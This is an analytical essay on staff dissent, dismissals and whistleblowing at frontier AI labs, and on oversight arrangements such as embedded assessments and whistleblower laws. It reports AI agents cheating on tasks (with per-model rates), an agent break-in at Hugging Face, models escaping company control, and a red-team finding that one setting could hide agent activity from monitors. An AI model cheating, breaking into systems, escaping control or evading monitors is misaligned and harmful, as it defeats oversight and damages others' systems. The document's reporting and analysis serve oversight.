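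Another critic, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026), doubts that the lead would be much use even if Anthropic kept it. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 expects the company to end up less than a month ahead, which would leave little time for extra safety research at the most dangerous stage. So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, argues that people who build such a dangerous technology because they can't stop others from doing so have a special duty to try to change that situation. Amodei has tried to do so by publicly supporting regulation since at least 2023, though he didn't call for a slower pace until September 2026.

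### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google's staff have the longest record of organised dissent, but most of it has been about who uses the company's AI. In 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition against Project Maven, in which Google helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google let the contract expire, and the protest led it to promise not to build AI for weapons. In 2024 about 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking it to end its military contracts, according to *TIME*. The company did not agree, and in February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons from its principles, almost seven years after making it.

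None of this shows how Google DeepMind decides whether a model is safe enough to release. In spring 2025 it published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model to the public, and 60 British politicians later accused it of breaking a commitment. Its staff did not publicly revolt over the delay. They may have agreed with the decision, objected privately, or cared more about other things.

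Meta's best-known internal warnings concerned chatbots and children. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025, citing unnamed people, that employees in several departments had raised concerns that the company's chatbots could engage in sexual role-play with minors. That August, Reuters published internal rules that had allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had Meta's chief ethicist, so review by several groups did not keep those passages out. Meta confirmed that the document was real and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them.

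xAI, now part of SpaceX, has had some of the most visible failures. Its chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler in July 2025, and around the turn of 2026 it produced sexualised images of real people on a large scale. CNN reported, partly from an unnamed source, that Elon Musk had long been unhappy with restrictions on Grok, and that three members of xAI's small safety team had recently left. No staff petition about safety at xAI is publicly known. That could mean the staff were content, but people who disagree with a dominant owner may also find it easier to leave than to organise.

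### Why a ranking of labs can't settle the question

Two sets of results allow a rough comparison. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to slow AI development, asks a panel of experts to grade companies' safety practices for its AI Safety Index. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), the security company Gray Swan measured how often AI agents cheated on tasks across 25 scenarios.

| Lab | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | Runs in which the model cheated, December 2026 |
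|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Claude Fable 5.2: 4.1% |
| OpenAI | C+ | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8% |
| Google DeepMind | C | Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0%; Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% |
| xAI | D | Grok 4.7: 50.9% |

Anthropic and OpenAI, the labs with the most public argument about safety, do better than Google DeepMind on both measures. xAI does badly on both, and Meta also received a D from the index. But Anthropic, where concern about safety is most widely shared, does no better than OpenAI on cheating, even though OpenAI has lost one group of safety staff after another.

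The two Google models are the best reason for caution. They come from one company, with presumably much the same culture, yet one cheated almost eight times as often as the other. Google ranks third of the four labs if judged by Neon and last if judged by Flash. Differences in how a company trains particular models, and for what purpose, can therefore matter more than anything its staff have in common. OpenAI also had a particular reason to reduce cheating in Astra, because agents trying to get away with cheating had broken into Hugging Face in July.

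Neither measure captures safety decisions very well. A model that rarely cheats might still be too dangerous to release, and a lab might deserve credit for holding back one that cheats all the time. The index scores companies on things like safety frameworks and whistleblowing policies, so it partly measures whether a lab has arrangements for dissent rather than whether they work. This edition also predates the summer 2026 escapes, which involved models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Despite the shared concern about safety at Anthropic, its faulty test set-up let Claude break into real systems.

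Even perfect measures would not help much with so few labs. Suppose someone ranked five labs by internal concern and again by safety. If concern and safety were unrelated, the two rankings would still match exactly, or differ only by a swap of two neighbouring labs, about once in 24 tries. There are dozens of ways to measure each, so a determined researcher could probably find a pair of measures that matched this closely.

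The labs also differ in many other ways that could affect safety. Google can pay for its research with advertising revenue, while Anthropic and OpenAI depend much more on selling AI. Meta has released the weights of many of its models, so it can't withdraw those models if something goes wrong. Musk has far more control over xAI than Amodei has over Anthropic.

A lab's behavior could also affect how much concern there is among its staff. A careful lab attracts worried people, who may then get the credit for its carefulness. A reckless lab gives its staff more to complain about, so frequent dissent could be a sign of danger, while silence could mean that staff are either satisfied or afraid. Following one lab over time, as Ellul and Yerramilli did with banks, would remove some of these problems. But in 2026 alone Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, discovered that its models had broken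 into other people's computers, sold shares to the public and delayed its next model, so it would be very hard to separate the effect of its staff's concern from other causes.

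## What happens when staff go public, leak, resign or are dismissed?

A lab can also have little open disagreement because the people who would have objected have already left. The economist Albert Hirschman wrote about this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes them stay longer and argue harder before they give up.

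Departures hurt an organisation that can't easily replace the people it loses. But Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railway gave poor service even though its customers could switch to trucks. The railway had public money to fall back on, so losing customers did it little harm, and those who switched first were the ones who would have complained most. A lab with plenty of money and applicants is in a similar position when a worried researcher quits. It fills the post, and there are probably fewer objections at its next safety meeting.

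Employees' objections can carry more weight when they might leave, as OpenAI's board found in 2023 when most of the staff threatened to move to Microsoft. People who never leave are easier to ignore. Hirschman repeats a story that President Lyndon Johnson greeted an aide who doubted the Vietnam War with "here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Johnson could listen politely because he knew what the aide would say and that the aide would be back the next day.

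Hirschman also saw that people can't fully leave an organisation whose products affect everyone. A researcher who quits an AI lab is still affected by its models, and so has a reason to stay and argue, or to leave and keep arguing from outside.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three worked on safety. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni was trying to get several companies to agree to keep their models' written reasoning readable so people could monitor it. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

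Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarises the newspaper's later report on how the company had investigated them. OpenAI suspected a leak after an article appeared in September about Astra's design, which was said to improve performance but make the model's reasoning less visible. Its security team called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the three had been sending disappearing messages to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. OpenAI also had other reasons to worry about spying, since one of its engineers had recently been arrested on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room.

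OpenAI has publicly given only general grounds for the dismissals. It said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). A spokesperson described a pattern of misconduct to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, but did not say what any of the three researchers had done.

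The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, replied on October 8 with *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. The table draws on the letter and on what they told reporters and posted online.

| Subject | The suspicion or complaint | The researchers' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Article about Astra's design | OpenAI reportedly suspected a leak | They were not the source, and the article undermined their own work |
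| Korbak's contact with METR | Korbak says OpenAI gave this as the reason, but only verbally | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still working out the rules |
| Balesni's contact with outside groups | Balesni says he lost his job for talking to them too much | Board members and executives knew of the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing material |
| An executive's email | Wang says OpenAI gave this as the reason | She had access for recruiting, opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |
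| A board-level memo | Rumours at OpenAI that they had shared it | Nobody had raised it with them |

These answers are specific enough for someone inside the company to check. IT records should show whether Wang asked for her access to the executive's email to be removed, as she says, and Balesni's managers know what he told them. OpenAI's statements contain no comparable details for outsiders to check, though the company may be unable to describe leaked information without revealing more of it. OpenAI told Forlini nothing that linked the dismissals to METR, which is hard to reconcile with Korbak's account.

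Greenblatt co-wrote METR's report on the break-in with two others, so Korbak had a legitimate reason to message him, but that would not have entitled Greenblatt to details of Astra's design. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. The disappearing messages look suspicious, but their deletion may also have destroyed evidence that would have cleared the researchers.

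Both sides could be partly right. The three may have broken a rule that OpenAI enforced more strictly because they had been campaigning inside the company. To find out, an investigator would need to know how OpenAI treats staff who share information just as carelessly for other reasons, such as to impress an investor.

Twenty House Democrats sent Altman 11 sets of questions on October 29 and asked for answers by November 13. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they wanted to know what the researchers had shared and with whom, why this justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else who raised safety concerns. The central facts of the case are still not public.

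### An earlier dismissal over an alleged leak

OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner of the Superalignment team and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on AI reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* cites a report by The Information that Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in the attempt to remove Altman.

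In a podcast interview that June, Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about safety that he had shared with three outside researchers months earlier, after removing anything sensitive. He had also sent board members a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets. He said the company reprimanded him for the memo and later told him it was the reason he was being fired rather than given another warning. OpenAI said the concerns he had raised did not lead to his dismissal.

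In both cases, OpenAI accused safety researchers of sharing secrets with outside experts, and the researchers replied that they had shared nothing sensitive and had followed normal practice. But Aschenbrenner had been demanding tighter security, while Korbak, Wang and Balesni wanted more openness towards outsiders, so OpenAI doesn't seem to punish only one opinion about secrecy. Both cases could be explained by OpenAI punishing people who take their concerns past their managers, or by it simply enforcing its rules on information.

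### The promise never to criticise OpenAI

A month after Aschenbrenner's dismissal, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in *Vox* why former OpenAI staff so rarely criticised the company. On leaving, they had to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them to criticise OpenAI or to mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, refused to sign, although he believed his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

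Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take shares back. Within about a week of the first article, the company had dropped the terms and released former employees from them.

Going public worked unusually well here. The complaint was about a written contract that anyone could read and hardly anyone was willing to defend, and OpenAI could fix it without delaying a product. Complaints about a model's safety rarely have any of these advantages.

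That July, Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement clauses, and said it would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

Eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote an open letter in June, arguing that confidentiality agreements prevented them from warning the public. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that they gave few details. That is true, but people who think a contract forbids them to disclose details can't easily provide them.

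### Jacob Coxon leaves and Evan Hubinger stays

Most people who resign from a lab attract little attention, but when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in early September 2026, his post on X drew 159 million views, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026). Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

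Coxon's full argument was more careful, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He thought the labs' safety work was inadequate given the pressure on the companies, but he did not accuse them of faking it. He thought researchers who could see the danger kept going because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

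Coxon worked on pre-training, so his resignation doesn't fit a simple division between safety staff and everyone else. Anthropic's leaders may also have found it harder to discount, because nobody could say that a pre-training researcher would object to every model.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied the next day that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Solving it would mean ensuring that AI far smarter than people behaves as intended.

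The two men largely agree about the danger, but one left and the other stayed. Hubinger presumably thinks he can do more good inside the company. If Anthropic is as far from a solution as he says, his work is badly needed. But his presence also helps Anthropic recruit and look responsible, even though he considers the company very dangerous.

Anthropic lets senior staff say alarming things in public. Newton notes that Hubinger had done so for years, including in a 2022 talk where he guessed that a sufficiently capable AI would murder us. But Hubinger criticised the state of the science and praised his employer's intentions, so his case doesn't show how Anthropic would treat someone who publicly opposed a particular launch.

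Congress was already paying attention. Newton reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that month to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, and that Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. By October 9, CBS News had a video about the testimony of an "Anthropic whistleblower", presumably Coxon. His post may have helped, but Sanders and Hawley both cited AI systems that had escaped their companies' control. Another Anthropic safety researcher's resignation in February, before those escapes, drew only modest attention.

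### Robinson's resignation and a petition from people who stayed

In criticism published a few weeks after Coxon's, David Robinson argued that OpenAI should stop relying on patching models after release, because nobody can patch a model that has permanently escaped human control.

This argument doesn't depend on any secret, so Robinson could make it in public without leaking anything. It also doesn't identify a specific test for OpenAI to run or a launch to delay. The company now has to find someone else to lead its safety reports, and people who accept the argument are unlikely to want the job.

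Other employees have tried to influence their companies without leaving. In July 2026 more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI employees among the signatories, more than a third of the total.

Signing the letter was relatively safe because a company can't easily dismiss 394 people, and because the signers were asking the government to act, not accusing any employer. The second reason also made the letter easier for leaders to agree with. In September Amodei called for a slowdown and Altman supported him. The letter may have shown them that many of their own staff would welcome one, although the break-ins that summer had given both men other reasons to want it.

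According to Korbak and colleagues, Wang coined the term "pacing" in this sense. Nothing suggests that OpenAI dismissed her for it, but employees who signed the petition may still wonder whether it did.

### Did any of this change a safety decision?

None of the resignations or dismissals is known to have stopped a launch. Neither Coxon nor Robinson asked for a particular model to be held back, and the dispute over the 2026 dismissals is about information. Coxon's departure was at most one of several possible influences on Anthropic's decision to delay its next model.

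The effects on oversight are a little clearer. Within days of Jan Leike resigning and criticising OpenAI in May 2024, Altman and Greg Brockman publicly defended the company's commitment to safety. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes them as saying that making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy". Less than two weeks later, OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee. The timing suggests that Leike's criticism contributed to the decision, though the company was about to train a new model and may have planned the committee anyway.

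Resignations can therefore lead a lab to accept more supervision even when they don't change the decision that caused them, though the people who resigned won't be there to use the new arrangement.

### Who is left to object?

Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that the number of people at OpenAI working on the safety of highly capable future AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16 that year. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of such AI (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI still had many dozens of people working on safety in a broader sense. In May, Fortune (2024) had asked whether they shared their former colleagues' concerns and felt able to act on them.

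An invented example shows why both matter. Ten people review a model that has a serious flaw. Four of them are worried about safety in general, and each has a 30% chance of noticing the flaw and reporting it. Each of the other six has a 10% chance. If they work independently, the chance that nobody reports the flaw depends on who leaves and who is afraid:

| Situation | Chance that nobody reports the flaw |
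|---|---|
| All ten review the model and speak freely | 13% |
| Three worried reviewers leave, and less worried people replace them | 27% |
| Nobody leaves, but fear makes everyone half as likely to report | 38% |
| Both | 54% |

In this example, frightening the whole group does more damage than losing three of its best critics. A dismissal can do both. Forlini reports that Wang said the message to her former colleagues was that they "could be next, without being told why". Korbak and colleagues also wrote that people they used to work with had become afraid to speak. They know many people at OpenAI, but they also have an obvious interest in the claim, and there is no published survey of the staff.

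Research in other workplaces makes this believable. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees from a range of industries and found that 85% had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Many feared looking like troublemakers or damaging a relationship they needed.

People can feel this way without seeing anyone punished. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) found that employees carry unwritten rules from one job to the next, such as never going over the boss's head or speaking up without solid data. Someone who believes these rules will probably take a colleague's dismissal as confirmation, even if the company had a good reason for it. A lab that wants people to speak up therefore has to explain justified dismissals in more detail than its lawyers might like.

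Estimates of how often employers retaliate vary with the group studied. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines alleged frauds at large American companies. Of the publicly named employees who had exposed a fraud, 82% said they had been dismissed, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. In a 2010 survey of US federal employees, only about a third of those identified as the source of a report of wrongdoing said they had experienced reprisals or threats. The federal survey includes many smaller disputes that never reached a newspaper. A researcher who publicly accuses a famous lab is probably closer to the employees in the fraud study, while one who questions a test result in a meeting is closer to those in the federal survey.

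Even after the dismissals, Axios found more than two dozen people willing to talk anonymously in late November. Fear may make staff speak up less in meetings without stopping them from talking to reporters, and both are bad for a lab's leaders.

### Leaks make everyone more secretive

After a leak, leaders have good reason to tell fewer people about the next problem, and staff who expect an investigation have good reason to use disappearing messages. Those messages make an investigator more suspicious, and leaders and staff each see the other's precautions as evidence of bad faith.

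A lab that responds to leaks by dividing up its information can make worse decisions, even if nobody loses a job. In the hidden-profile experiments, groups went wrong because important facts stayed with one member. Deliberately dividing up information creates the same problem. The engineers who know about a weakness in the monitoring may never meet the ones who know what the new model can do.

Staff have also accused OpenAI of restricting what they could publish. When a researcher left over this, the company denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its work on the economics of AI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. The company could have expanded this work and still stopped staff from publishing embarrassing findings.

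Secrecy towards the government is a related problem. Constantin reports that OpenAI wrote to Casar on August 31 in reply to an earlier letter about its security incidents. According to the House Democrats, the reply did not mention the two employees' warning about monitoring, which the Democrats learned about from *The New York Times*. They might never have known to ask about the warning without a leak.

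### Pressure from outside, and its limits

Lawmakers responded to the disputes of 2024 mainly by asking questions. Whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that OpenAI's agreements illegally restricted what staff could tell the authorities. Press Herald (2024) reports that Senator Chuck Grassley raised this complaint in a letter to OpenAI that also cited the rushed launch of GPT-4o. In a separate letter, published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, senators noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to forbid retaliation and provide channels for whistleblowers, and asked whether OpenAI followed the same practices. Whistleblower Network News connects that letter with the agreements *Vox* had published.

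These letters made OpenAI explain itself, but a company can answer a letter without changing how it tests a model. The 2026 letter goes further and asks OpenAI to keep its pause on its most capable models until there is independent oversight, though the signatories can't impose that themselves.

Outside pressure can also make an internal dispute harder to settle. On the day the 2026 dismissals became public, a campaigner quoted in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) accused Altman of "allegedly firing the very people hired to keep us safe". After that, OpenAI could hardly admit it had been too harsh without seeming to confirm the accusation. The researchers had become symbols of a cause, although they wrote that they would rather have avoided public attention.

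### When is it fair to dismiss someone for talking?

There is a serious safety argument for confidentiality. A thief who steals a powerful model can run it without any of the lab's safeguards, and someone who knows how a lab monitors its agents can look for ways around the monitoring. Leaking a dangerous technique can encourage competitors to copy it. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wanted to prevent a race towards models whose reasoning nobody can read, so they had good reason to regret an article from which other companies could learn that such a design might work. Aschenbrenner had warned that OpenAI guarded its secrets too loosely.

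Confidentiality also protects dissent. An employee who thinks a launch has a 5% chance of ending in disaster may say so in a private meeting but keep quiet if the number could be in a newspaper the next day. If a lab never enforced its confidentiality rules, it would also have to trust thousands of employees to judge which secrets were harmless to reveal.

But outsiders depend on employees to find out what a lab has left out of its reports, and the lab's leaders decide what counts as confidential. They can use a rule meant to keep a model's design secret to protect themselves from embarrassment. A vague rule makes this easier, because nearly everyone who works with outside experts will break it under some reading. Staff who can't tell what the rule forbids will avoid even conversations the company would have allowed.

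Much therefore depends on whether the researchers could have known they were breaking a rule, and whether OpenAI would have dismissed anyone else for the same thing. OpenAI says its policies were clear, but the researchers say the company was still developing the relevant ones during an unprecedented investigation. OpenAI could publish the policy as it stood in August without revealing anything about Astra.

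Wang says she opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes. If so, she did what a security team should want everyone to do. If OpenAI dismissed her even partly because of the email, the next employee who opens the wrong one has a good reason not to tell anyone.

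## Which arrangements let a lab make use of disagreement?

People who are afraid to raise a problem in a meeting may still report it if they can stay anonymous or if the law protects them. A lab can also promise a reasoned answer to every objection, let outsiders look for faults, or allow a safety officer to stop a launch. OpenAI and Anthropic have each adopted some of these measures.

| Arrangement | OpenAI | Anthropic |
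|---|---|---|
| Veto for a safety officer | No, but a board committee can hold back a release | On paper, with no rule for a deadlock with the chief executive |
| Written answer to a written objection | No published right | No published right, but criticism of Risk Reports reaches the board |
| Anonymous reporting | Yes, through the Compliance team | Yes, for breaches of its scaling policy |
| Auditors working inside the company | Four pilots announced in November 2026 | One pilot in March 2026, and a promise of continuing access |

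The same laws protect staff at both companies, though they leave out many of the people and complaints described so far.

### A veto for a safety officer

If a safety officer has a veto, a model can't move to its next stage until the officer agrees. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer comes closest to having this power. But when AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, analysed Anthropic's reporting rules, the officer was Jared Kaplan, who is also the company's chief science officer. Someone responsible for scientific progress has a reason to approve the next model. A veto can also be worthless if the chief executive can dismiss the officer. Evidence from banks suggests that a knowledgeable board matters at least as much as the officer's rank.

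A veto over launches also doesn't prevent dangers that arise before launch. The model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was never going to be released, so nobody would have asked a launch officer to approve it. The veto has to cover internal use and risky tests too.

Officers may hesitate to block a launch indefinitely, so a lab could also let them impose a short hold. Suppose releasing a dangerous model is 500 times as bad as a week's delay, and a week of extra testing has a 50% chance of revealing any danger. The delay is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 0.4%. An officer who could renew the hold every week would have a permanent veto in practice, so the board could require its consent for a second hold.

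### A written objection that gets a written answer

NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission let staff put an objection in writing and get written reasons from someone who can change the decision. No frontier lab is known to give its staff this right.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) encourages staff to discuss safety concerns with colleagues first. If that fails, they can go to the Compliance team, which consults experts and may pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Compliance checks whether the right people are deciding with enough information, and may leave the decision alone if it concludes that they are. Compliance promises to say when the review is over, but not to explain the outcome.

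OpenAI handles reports of misconduct more formally than safety concerns. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30. If the allegation is credible, an investigator collects documents and interviews those involved. The company says that its review of a safety concern is not a formal investigation, and notes that people can disagree about safety in good faith. Forgoing an investigation is sensible when people disagree about how much risk to accept, but an investigator could check a factual claim such as "our monitor misses a tenth of attacks".

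The difference also affects which objections are reviewed thoroughly. An employee who suspects that a manager deliberately broke a safety rule can ask for a misconduct investigation, but one who thinks the rule itself is reckless gets only the lighter review.

If each objection included a probability and a date, the lab would also build the record it needs to judge whose warnings tend to be right. One danger is that managers learn to write polite refusals. Lawyers may also discourage staff from writing anything down, because a warning can become evidence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) mentions that a federal court made the bank Capital One hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach.

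### Anonymous reports, and who reads them

OpenAI has had an anonymous reporting line since April 2024. The compliance team runs it and can exchange messages with people who use it without learning who they are. The team also decides whether a safety concern goes to the board's committee, so the line doesn't give staff direct access to directors.

Anthropic lists three channels for its employees: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting violations of its safety commitments under the Responsible Scaling Policy. In the version of the rules that AIWI analysed, anonymous reports went through an outside service to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also approves the decisions that staff might be complaining about. Reports about the officer's behaviour went to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei,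 who is the chief executive's sister. An employee who suspected that both the officer and the chief executive had ignored the policy might not have trusted this arrangement.

Anthropic's anonymous channel covers breaches of the policy, so it doesn't help an employee who thinks the policy itself is bad. Once the company dropped its promise to pause, staff could no longer report it for breaking that promise.

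Anonymous reporters are often easy to identify. If three people ran a test, their manager can probably guess which of them reported the result. An anonymous reporter also can't join the meeting where colleagues discuss the concern, and those colleagues can't take the reporter's expertise into account.

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, sets a minimum standard for internal reporting. Large developers must give staff who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous channel for raising concerns, and must send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. At least once a quarter, they must also share the reports and their responses with officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing. OpenAI's published procedure for safety concerns doesn't mention monthly updates, though the company may provide them anyway. The quarterly rule should stop managers from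 hiding a pattern of complaints from the board, but directors will see many complaints about a launch only after it has happened.

### Auditors with a desk inside the lab

Outside experts used to test a model mostly when it was nearly ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo and others therefore want embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators work inside a company with access to its systems, documents and staff.

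The first took place at Anthropic in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, changing a single setting could disguise the agents' activity and make the monitors much less likely to check it. METR thought this would have been very hard to notice without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure, so an outsider with only a copy of the model would have had little chance of finding it.

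METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, then investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI. They could not question the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had restricted what the two groups could see.

That month, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators permanently, whatever its competitors did. On September 12, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access" too. Ten days later, OpenAI set out seven principles for outside assessors. One was that companies should have time to fix a problem before assessors publish it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That delay is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals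 could use.

In the letter they wrote after their dismissal, Korbak and colleagues urged the company to keep Altman's promise and asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups.

### What OpenAI has carried out so far

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors. The table covers the two completed assessments and the two new fixed-length pilots.

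| Assessor and host | Length | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | 3 weeks, one person | Monitoring of internal agents |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | 6 days | The Hugging Face break-in |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 4 months, six people | Whether models secretly work against their developers |
| Transluce at OpenAI | 6 weeks from early December | OpenAI's own alignment tests |

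The new pilots improve on OpenAI's earlier practice. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce controls its own report, accepts no payment, and can take disagreements to the Safety and Security Committee. The committee will also get the full, unredacted findings, which will give its members a source of information that doesn't depend on OpenAI's managers.

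But OpenAI decides what Transluce can see, and Transluce doesn't consider the access "employee-like". Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so it could not tell the public what it found about a model like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

Limits on an assessor's conversations with staff matter most for dissent. Charnock and colleagues note that employees may tell an assessor about concerns they have not raised with management. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation, so a frightened employee couldn't confide in the team without OpenAI knowing first. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026),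 Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly dropping. Mowshowitz was glad OpenAI had started without being forced, but agreed that it had not done what Altman promised. That seems right. However, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasises Apollo's right to explain publicly how it was restricted, so readers should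 at least learn where the access fell short.

Goodfire's independence is more doubtful. It will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

Anthropic has also let outsiders see more since its pledge. METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research in October drew on extensive internal data. But that review covered only one question and doesn't show that the continuing arrangement Amodei promised is in place. Google and Meta gave METR access to their best internal models earlier in the year, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

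Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a published response from the company. They point out that a lab that volunteers for this risks embarrassment and lawsuits that a more secretive competitor avoids. A legal requirement would remove that disadvantage. Illinois has a more limited requirement in SB 315, under which large developers must hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with that law.

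### Which warnings does the law protect?

An employer's promise not to retaliate can be hard to enforce. AIWI warns that company policies usually don't create legal rights, because American employment contracts tend to let employers dismiss people at will. It also cites research finding that over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve people who reported internally. This shows that employees need protection before they contact a regulator, but it doesn't prove that internal reporting is riskier, since most people probably tell their employer first.

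The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would help, but Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and it apparently remains a bill.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague in such a job who can investigate or correct the problem |
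| EU whistleblower directive | Current and former employees, contractors, job applicants and others | Breaches of many EU laws, including the AI Act since August 2026 | The company or the authorities, and the public in limited cases |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Employees and contractors | Violations of federal law involving AI, serious dangers that a company fails to address, and security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology | Federal authorities, Congress, or a superior |

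SB 53 protects some reports about lawful conduct, because a danger can be catastrophic without anyone breaking a rule. But it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An employee who thinks a chatbot will harm lonely teenagers would usually have to rely on another law. Jacob Coxon, the pre-training researcher who resigned from Anthropic, might also have to if managing safety risks was not part of his job. California's general whistleblower law covers all employees, but only when they report something they reasonably believe to be illegal.

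SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so staff can report a broken promise as a violation. This protection is useful, but a company can weaken it by promising less. The act doesn't protect people who talk to journalists or to an outside evaluator such as METR. If a covered employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

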